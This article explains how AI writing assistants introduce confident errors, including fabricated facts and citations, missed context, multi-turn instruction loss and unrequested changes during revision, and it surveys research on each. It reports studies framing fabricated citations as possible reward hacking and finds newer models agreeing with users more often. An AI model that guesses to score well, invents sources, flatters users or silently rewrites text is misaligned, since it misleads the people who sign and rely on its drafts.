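# Drafting with an AI assistant: how confident errors enter a text, why they are missed, and what citations and source disclosures can do

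## What drafting with an assistant involves, and why the assistant guesses

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text on request. People use assistants to write letters, reports and legal briefs. They describe the document they want, read the draft and ask for revisions. The result is often fluent and useful, but it can also contain confident errors, which are false or unsupported statements written in the same assured prose as the true ones around them. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Naming something that does not exist, such as a made-up court case or journal article, is called fabrication.

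### One letter, from request to finished page

Suppose a caseworker at a tenants' charity needs a two-page letter asking the city council to inspect a damp block of flats. The caseworker gives an AI assistant a few lines about the purpose and tone, along with a survey of forty flats.

The model receives much more than those few lines. The product puts the developer's standing instructions in front of them and adds the text of the survey. It may also add notes or past conversations it has stored about this user, which developers call memory. It may also search the web or a shared folder, a step called retrieval, and paste what it finds into the same input. The context is everything the model has in front of it when it writes.

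The caseworker does not see most of this assembly. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model draws on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account, the software determines when to use them and when to search the web, and a "memory sources" view shows some of what it used. The user therefore cannot assume either that a search took place or that one did not.

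The model produces a draft within seconds. The caseworker asks for something shorter and firmer, and the model writes again with the old draft and the new request in its context. In one of two further rounds, the caseworker asks for references to support the health claims. The caseworker then copies the text onto letterhead, signs it and sends it out under the charity's name, including sentences whose content nobody at the charity supplied.

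### How the model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the context, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

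Suppose the letter has reached the words "the council must reply within". The model might assign 35% to "14", 30% to "28", and the rest to other numbers, and the random draw yields "14". A few lines later, "Yours faith" continues with "fully" at close to 100%. The two look alike on the page because the product shows the tokens without their probabilities. Since "14 days" is now part of the context, later sentences will tend to be consistent with it, which can make a weak guess look well supported.

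Printing the probabilities would be of limited help, because a low figure can reflect a choice between two good synonyms as easily as doubt about a fact. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant can also make the probabilities less accurate. Before that training, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its success rate on multiple-choice questions, according to OpenAI plots reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that models' probabilities may match less closely afterwards.

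A model can write "I am not sure", but it produces those words by the same process as any others, and only where training has made them likely. Kalai and colleagues asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Many current assistants write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which corrects some errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a related model that reasons first, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. This kind of reasoning doesn't help when the model needs a date it never learned.

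### Rare facts

A model can output "I don't know" instead of a guess. The most influential recent explanation of why it guesses comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, who published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their explanation covers both the statistics of how models learn facts and the way developers grade models.

The statistical half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge corpus of text. Kalai and colleagues show that errors follow even if every sentence in that corpus is true. Their argument runs through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.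 Each falsehood that passes this test makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, yet the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. True statements that fail the test add errors too, because a model whose probabilities match its training text must then have put the missing probability on other low-ranked statements, and most of those are false. The result is a lower bound:

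error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones, so a model that has not seen the date cannot tell which is right and must make errors when it writes.

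How often this happens depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the corpus repeats it many times. The paper's examples of facts that appear only once include details from obituaries and the notes of town meetings. A letter about one block of flats consists largely of such details.

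Models have been notorious for inventing references to published work, even though by this argument they should get them right, since papers are listed on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may have a different cause, which is that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. The suggestion is reasonable, but they do not test it.

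Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The bound applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and developers can train a model to depart from that text.

### Grading that rewards a guess

They do so in post-training, the later stage in which they adjust a model with examples, ratings and tests so that it answers usefully. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

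Take a model whose best guess at a date has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and a blank earns 0, so guessing wins, and it would still win at 1%. Now deduct one point for a wrong answer. The guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, and the blank is better. In general, with confidence c and a penalty of k points, a guess is worth c − k(1 − c), which is above zero only when

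c > k/(1 + k)

A penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 next to the 75% bar. That is a slip; the formula gives 3, as the *Nature* version has it.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Such scoring can rank a model that guesses above one that makes fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

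The *Nature* paper also reports an experiment on four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check raised the score for all four models at every penalty.

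In the same runs, the models abstained more often when the stated stakes were higher, but not nearly enough. When the stated stakes were equivalent to a 3-point or 9-point penalty, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. It is therefore worth telling an assistant that a wrong figure is worse than a gap, but many guesses will remain. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports an effect of roughly similar size from a study by the firm First Page Sage, in which one instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%.

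### Does the grading cause the guessing?

The arithmetic is indisputable, but it may not explain what assistants do. Kalai and colleagues ran their experiment on finished models, rather than training one model under two scoring rules and comparing the results. They claim that scores influence development indirectly, through developers' choices of data, methods and models to release. This is plausible but undemonstrated.

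Human raters and other models also grade a model's answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that much post-training relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate human ratings, and that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Models that act as judges tend to favour longer answers, even when those answers contain errors. If this is right, new scoring rules for benchmarks would leave much of the pressure to guess in place. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complains more broadly in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that developers optimise for speed, satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. Kalai and colleagues grant that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use.

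*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal. Naboulsi put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some fresh from pretraining and others after various amounts of post-training, and varied only whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in those fresh from pretraining, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups, or 41.5 points with three more models added. Asking only for a longer answer did not have the same effect. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

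These results are what the incentive account predicts. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and that pattern did not appear. The other results could arise simply because a model that has learned to follow instructions supplies citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

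The models in that study were also fairly small. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published in the Russian magazine TechInsider in November 2026, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never invent references but have become more likely to agree with the user. I would not generalize Naboulsi's result to every assistant on sale, but it does show that asking some models for sources can produce the errors that sources should prevent.

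### The errors that matter in a draft

Benchmarks mostly count wrong answers to short questions. A two-page letter can contain more kinds of error, and what a reader needs to notice an error depends on its kind.

| Error | In the caseworker's letter | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A 14-day deadline for the council's reply that no rule sets | Looking up the rule |
| Invented source | A study of damp and asthma that nobody wrote | Searching for the title |
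| Real source misused | A genuine health report, cited for a figure it does not contain | Opening the report and finding the passage |
| Unstated assumption | The letter treats the council as the landlord, but a housing association owns the block | Knowing the case |
| Silent omission | The survey lists three flats with infants, and the letter leaves them out | Comparing the letter with the survey |

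Only the unstated assumption regularly shows in the text, and only to a reader who knows the situation. The caseworker will probably stop at "as the landlord, you", but a colleague who proofreads for style will not. Kalai and colleagues give a small example in which the model assumes a question about phones refers to mobiles when the person meant land lines. They leave such errors out of their theory because the prompt and answer alone do not reveal them.

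Readers can spot an invented fact if it contradicts another sentence or something they already know, but otherwise it looks like any other fact. Invented and misused sources, which fall into five types of citation error, look legitimate until someone searches for them or opens them. Omissions leave no trace in the text. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the patient had had symptoms, and a note without that detail still reads as complete.

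Good prose makes errors harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers from several anonymised models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The raters often treated an answer as correct because it was relevant or consistent. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. The study is interpretive, so it doesn't estimate how often errors slip through, but its description of tired readers relying on form fits someone reading a fourth revision.

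### Error rates in late 2026

Assistants make far fewer factual errors than they did a year ago. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in fields like medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three of the company's prompt sets, while Luna's was over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two.

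GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on user-flagged conversations. In one test directly relevant to drafting, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable, and graders check whether the final message mentions this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra.

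Other developers report progress too. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, relays benchmark results in which Google's model was the least likely to hallucinate. But models still make errors on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. On 4 December, Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored 92.4%.

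Readers can't tell from a figure like "52.5% fewer" how many errors remain unless they know the starting number. Suppose the caseworker's letter grows into a report with 60 checkable claims. If the older model got 20% of such claims wrong, the report would contain 12 errors with the older model and 5.7 with the newer one. If the older model got 2% wrong, the same reduction would lower the count from 1.2 to about 0.6.

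OpenAI does not give a baseline error rate for ordinary use. It chooses the prompts for these tests because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the resulting rates do not reflect how often errors occur in production. Blake reports that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced the error rate on OpenAI's internal tests from 53.6% to 16.7%. That still leaves an error in about one response in six at low reasoning effort, but given how the prompts were chosen, the caseworker may see errors much less often.

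What a rate counts matters as much. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, calculates its "hallucination rate" only from questions the model failed to get right. The rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5's 86% measures how often it guesses when it does not know, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

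Error rates for typical conversations are available for older models, but they vary greatly with the method of measurement. A chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. A later OpenAI comparison, summarised by Aigazine, puts the same model's rates at 1.1% of claims, which is lower, and 7.3% of responses, which is higher. In that comparison, its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, got 0.8% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses.

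The longer a text is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If errors were independent, a report with 60 claims would have a 38% chance of containing at least one at an error rate of 0.8% per claim, and a 94% chance at 4.5%. Real errors cluster, and the argument about rare facts implies that they do so in names, dates and local figures. The caseworker's letter has many of those, so its error rate could be well above the same model's average.

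## Briefing the assistant: what happens when it has only part of the context

The error rates above mostly cover statements that are false in any document. A draft can also contain a statement that is true in general but wrong for the case at hand, because the assistant lacked a fact the answer depends on. The term "partial context" refers to this problem and also to cases where the user cannot see what information the assistant had.

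### A real rule applied to the wrong case

Suppose someone in a law office asks an AI assistant for a memo on how long a client has to appeal a judgment in a US federal civil case. The user gives the court and the date of the judgment but doesn't mention that the opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they don't know it matters. The draft gives the client 30 days and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But when the United States or a federal agency is a party, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days.

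Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, put a version of this case through the checks that evaluators usually apply to legal answers. The cited rule exists, covers the right topic, and sets the 30-day limit that the answer states. The error appears only when someone checks whether the rule applies to this client, which requires the one fact missing from the request. The mistake matters even though the true limit is longer, because a client who reads the memo on day 40 may give up an appeal that is still open.

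Three gaps make this error harder to catch than a plain false fact. The first is that the assistant does not have information the user has. If the draft had given 45 days, anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the rule. But the rulebook does not name this client's opponent, so checking the memo against it would not show that 30 days is wrong.

The user, meanwhile, cannot see what the assistant assumed. "Assumed" here means only that the text is right if the opponent is a private party and wrong otherwise. In the caseworker's letter, the assumption was at least visible in the phrase "as the landlord, you", but the memo has no such phrase. The user knows who the opponent is but has no reason to connect that with the number of days in the memo.

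The memo then goes to a supervising lawyer, who sees neither the request nor the assumption. This lawyer may know the 60-day rule well but believe the memo's writer had ruled it out. Opening the citation helps only if the lawyer also reads the next paragraph of the rule and asks who the opponent is.

Lawyers learn which facts to report, but most people never do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) collects evidence on people who go to court without a lawyer. In a US survey, chief judges and court clerks said that missing material information was a recurring problem in these people's filings. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay participants reported legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers given the same facts. Someone who doesn't know that a fact matters won't think to include it when briefing the assistant, or notice that it is missing from the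 draft.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often add missing facts later in the conversation, when a draft reminds them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle information that arrives this way. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named it an Outstanding Paper.

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces. One of these instructions is an arithmetic problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add, one at a time, that he is fighting his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that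 has everything except the melting rate when it answers will get three hours instead of the correct five.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces, chose which one to reveal next and reworded it to suit the conversation. Nothing in the input indicated to the tested model that more information was coming. The tested model could attempt an answer after every message, so it often had several chances. The conversation ended when an attempt was right or the pieces ran out. As a control, Laban and colleagues also gave each model all the reworded pieces at once in a bulleted list, to test whether the rewording did any harm.

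They used 600 instructions from six tasks and tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the tasks and the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test. Scores run from 0 to 100. They are the percentage of right answers for the first four tasks and a measure of text quality for the last two.

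| Task | What the model had to produce | Whole instruction | In pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Math | The answer to a school arithmetic problem | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | A sentence describing a table | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 |

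All 15 models did worse when the instruction came in pieces, losing 39% of their score on average. When the same pieces came together in a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to separate two kinds of loss. They define aptitude as the model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which reflects its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average. A user who briefs an assistant piece by piece may therefore get an excellent draft one day and a poor one the next from the same facts.

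Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their answers were a third longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. Models also proposed complete answers too early, guessing details the user had not yet given, then relied on those answers and patched them as new facts came in. They gave most weight to the first and last messages and tended to overlook the ones in between. If the user who wants the appeal memo first mentions the Department of Veterans Affairs in a third message, the memo with the 30-day deadline is already in the context, and the assistant may never change the deadline.

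Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces and sent one piece per message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two messages. Their performance dropped only slightly on a translation task, where each message added two sentences of a German document, probably because they could translate each pair of sentences almost independently. A memo made up of independent sections should likewise be affected less than one where a late fact changes everything before it.

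The remedies helped only partly. When the simulated user restated everything in a last message, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for whole instructions. The bulleted list in a fresh conversation scored 90.9, so the old conversation, still in the context, seems to cause much of the remaining loss. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the average only to 65.3. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made GPT-4o far more consistent on whole instructions, but a spread of about 30 points remained on split ones. The advice to users is to start again with all the requirements in one message.

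### Unreliable models or unclear users?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They consider an early guess reasonable because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive answers. They also object that the simulated users supplied new information but did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, so a model could take the next message as a sign that the user accepted its answer so far.

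They express the argument as a formula, in which the sum runs over everything the user might mean:

p(answer | conversation) = Σ p(answer | intent) × p(intent | conversation)

The first factor is the model's skill at a clearly stated task, and the second is how well it infers the task from the conversation. Suppose a model always applies the appeal rule correctly when told the type of opponent, but the request alone makes a private opponent 90% likely. It will give 60 days only 10% of the time, and more legal knowledge won't raise that figure. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the problem, because without more information they default to what an average user would mean.

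This describes the appeal memo well, because the decisive fact is nowhere in the context. It fits the experiment less well, because the model had received every piece by the end of a failed conversation, and it scored nearly full marks when given the same pieces in a bulleted list.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose supports the same conclusion. They place another model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant to turn the conversation so far into one complete request. On four of the six tasks, this raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% for whole instructions. The paper gives that last figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores it lists average 91%. The mediator worked from the same conversation, with only a few general rules added, so the conversation must have contained the facts it needed. The rules came from examples in the same benchmark,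 so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues also describe the loss as a constant 60% or so across models, but they misread the original results, in which the models kept about 60% of their score.

Their objection to the simulated users is fair, since a real user who notices a wrong assumption will often correct it. But the user with the appeal memo does not notice, so a simulated user who never objects is quite realistic in that case. Laban and colleagues expect real losses to be larger than those they measured, partly because real conversations can end before the user has supplied all the information. Neither team tested real users or open-ended writing, so the size of the loss in ordinary drafting is unknown.

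### Newer models

The loss has shrunk since 2025 but persists. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest gains were in Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower in conversation than with complete instructions by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions yet lost more than Luna, so a good result there does not guarantee a good one in conversation. The summary task, the closest of the six to drafting from documents, was the most stable. Luna is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so these results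 do not show how the largest current ones behave.

Training may close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports results for five models. The only model answers they learned from were their own answers to full instructions. Part of the training taught them to wait mid-conversation instead of answering at once. The paper concludes that the gap is "largely closeable" through training, which contradicts the claim by Liu and colleagues that better training alone cannot resolve it. The test sets were small, with around 100 instructions per task.

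A search tool does not remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) turned 750 questions that each require several facts into conversations and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the question arrived in pieces, even though the system searched with everything the user had said so far. Some of the loss came from worse searches, because the reworded question brought up different documents. But even when the system found every supporting passage for both versions of a question, the piecemeal version scored 11.6 points lower out of 100. One model, Gemma 4 31B, lost only 0.7 points on average, although its answers varied more from run to run.

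For the appeal memo, a search would probably find both the 30-day and the 60-day paragraphs. The assistant would find the opponent's name only if it could also search the case file and something in the request led it to look there.

### When the user supplies the error

In the original version of the appeal example, the user does name the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" The assistant has the decisive fact, but the question contains a false premise, the 30-day deadline. The assistant could easily support a yes with a real rule.

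The risk is greater when the user asks for a draft. The assistant can answer no to a question, but if it follows the instruction "write a memo explaining that the client has 30 days", it repeats the mistake. As with the guessed "14 days" in the caseworker's letter, later parts of the text then depend on the figure. The memo may calculate a filing date from it and build a timetable around that date. The user then reads their own belief in professional prose, with a citation attached, and may take this as confirmation.

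Lou and Shin consider this the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most likely one, but they do not measure it. They cite a related result from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no proper answer, including questions with false premises. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. The figure combines several kinds of unanswerable question, so it does not show how often models accept a false premise. But it suggests that better reasoning does not automatically make a model challenge the user more. The Stanford study mentioned earlier is consistent with this, since it found the newest models more likely to agree with users.

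A neutral request avoids some of this. A user who asks "What is the deadline, and what does it depend on?" gives the assistant no figure to agree with and directly requests the exception.

### Choosing how to brief

The user with the appeal memo can combine several options. For a document like this, the best combination is probably to have the assistant ask questions before it writes and then state its assumptions at the top of the draft. This is a judgement based on how the errors arise, because no experiment has compared all the options.

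Giving the assistant one full brief has the strongest evidence, since every model in the split-instruction experiment did better with everything in one message. For legal work, Taranukhin and Shwartz list the context that an answer depends on, including the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. A brief that also named the parties would have given the assistant the information it needed for the deadline.

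The weakness of briefing is that the user has to know what to include, and pasting in everything is a poor substitute. When Lou and Shin put sentences about beautiful scenery around law-exam questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. They also cite Joren and colleagues (2025), who found that models grew more confident as they received more context, even when it was not enough to answer the question. A long brief that omits the opponent's name could therefore lead the assistant to answer "30 days" more confidently than a short brief with the same omission.

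The user can ask the assistant to list the facts that would change the answer and to wait for replies before it drafts. This is the only option that can help a user who does not know which facts matter. In the appeal example, the assistant only needs to ask whether the United States or a federal agency is a party.

Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, tested having a model ask follow-up questions about flawed legal documents. They posted the results in October 2026 but used a late-2024 version of GPT-4o. They wrote requirements for three types of document: a tenant's letter about a problem in an apartment, a contract of sale and an employment contract. For each type, they prepared five flawed texts, most of which lacked required facts. The model compared each text with the requirements and asked questions. The researchers answered them, and the model wrote a corrected version.

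The model's questions covered everything missing in 14 of the 15 texts. In the other, a sale, they left out whether the date of sale differed from the date of delivery. Only 10 of the corrected texts met the requirements, including all five tenant's letters but just one of the five employment contracts. So after the right questions and answers, the user still has to check that the draft reflects the answers correctly.

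The researchers found no invented facts in the corrected texts, but their definition was lenient. When one tenant wrote that a leak had ruined a computer, the model added that the computer was essential for work and that its loss had caused significant inconvenience. The researchers did not count this as a hallucination, but a tenant who signs such a letter is making claims that nobody checked.

The model in this test also had a written list of requirements to compare the text with. An assistant given only a bare request for a memo has to work out that the type of opponent matters. It may also ask too many questions. GPT-4o went beyond the requirements despite instructions not to, and a user who faces fifteen questions may stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a training method for this problem. The developer hides part of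 what a simulated user wants, limits how many questions the assistant can ask, and rewards it for the value of the information it recovers.

The user can tell the assistant to leave a marked blank, such as "[opponent: private or federal?]", wherever it lacks a fact, instead of filling in a likely value. The blank is easy to see, even for a reviewer who never saw the conversation. But the assistant can mark a gap only if it recognises that something is missing, and a memo that states a 30-day deadline doesn't look incomplete. A later revision can also replace a blank with a guess.

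Lauritsen and Westermann tested a model on an employment contract template with five blanks surrounded by fixed wording. The model often changed the fixed wording too, for example by adding a date or altering a number. Anyone who uses blanks in a standard form should compare the result with the original.

**A list of assumptions.** The assistant writes the draft and states its assumptions, such as "This memo assumes that no federal agency is a party." That line would probably have exposed the error to the user, who knows the opponent, and to the supervising lawyer, who knows the rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a similar but more elaborate card that accompanies each legal answer and records its context, its important claims and how well the cited sources support them.

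However, the assistant produces the list of assumptions in the same way as the draft, so it can leave out the one that matters or bury it among trivial ones. The list is most useful at the top of the document, because a reviewer will not see it if it stays in the chat. Unlike the full brief, the list has not been tested directly.

When a conversation has gone wrong, the user can collect everything in one message and send it in a new chat, which removes the assistant's earlier mistakes from the context. Li and colleagues tested part of this idea by replacing all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failed conversations but spoiled 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Some of those answers would have changed on any second try. Still, the figures are a reason to restart when the draft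 is clearly bad and to keep a copy when it is mostly good. Repeated editing in the old chat can also damage a draft.

Laban and colleagues suggest having the assistant write the new brief by asking it, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far", but how it does this matters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 54.7%, while the mediator's rewritten request raised it to 73.9%. In an example of its rules, the mediator must use only what the user has provided and ignore the assistant's replies.

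The user should apply the same rule to the consolidated brief and delete anything they did not say themselves. Otherwise "the opponent is a private company" can enter the new chat as if the user had said it. If nobody has mentioned the Department of Veterans Affairs by then, the new memo will probably give 30 days again.

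## Revising over many turns: how a draft loses content and gains errors

A draft can get worse even when the assistant has all the facts it needs, because a request for one change may lead the assistant to alter other parts of the text too. The risk depends partly on how the product carries out the request.

### Rewriting the whole text or editing a part

One way a model can revise a draft is to rewrite everything, including the sentences the user wanted to keep. It generates those sentences again token by token instead of copying them. The old wording makes the same wording very likely but doesn't guarantee it.

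The other way is to edit only part of the text. The model writes an instruction for ordinary software, such as "replace this sentence with that one", and the software leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The two methods can look the same in a chat window because the user gets back a complete letter either way.

Suppose the caseworker's letter contains the sentence "Surveyors saw mould in 11 of the 40 flats and suspected it in 6 more." The caseworker asks the assistant for a shorter opening paragraph. The assistant may write a good opening but also change the sentence about mould, half a page further down, to "Surveyors found mould in 17 of the 40 flats." The new sentence counts the six suspected cases as confirmed, but it is tidier than the old one, and someone who checks only the opening will miss the change.

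In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. One student thought the perks did not outweigh the cons and concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready. The researchers told Claude Haiku to correct the grammar. It wrote instead that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason, but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added a remark about production costs.

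The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may explain some of the additions but hardly explains the reversal. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, GPT-5 mini changed the essays' meaning more than the students did in their own revisions. These were small models, so the largest current ones may do better.

### Twenty edits in a row

The fullest evidence on repeated editing comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft Research published in April 2026 and described in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The researchers had to find a way to grade edited documents without having experts write thousands of correct versions for comparison.

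They avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second tells it to merge the files into one again, in date order. A perfect model returns the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage:

score = sim(s, M(M(s, forward edit), backward edit))

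Here, s is the original document, M is what the model returns, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1. The model received each instruction in a fresh session, so it could not look back at the original. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions. Some edits destroy information. Reordering sections, for example, loses the original order, so the instruction also tells the model to record that order in a separate file.

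The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. Each environment contains real documents, five to ten pairs of edits, and related but unneeded files that imitate a cluttered work folder.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not. A loss of 25% therefore means that the weighted score fell by 25 points, not that a quarter of the sentences are wrong. General measures of similarity were a poor substitute for these programs. When GPT-5.4 acted as a judge, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores on the harder cases.

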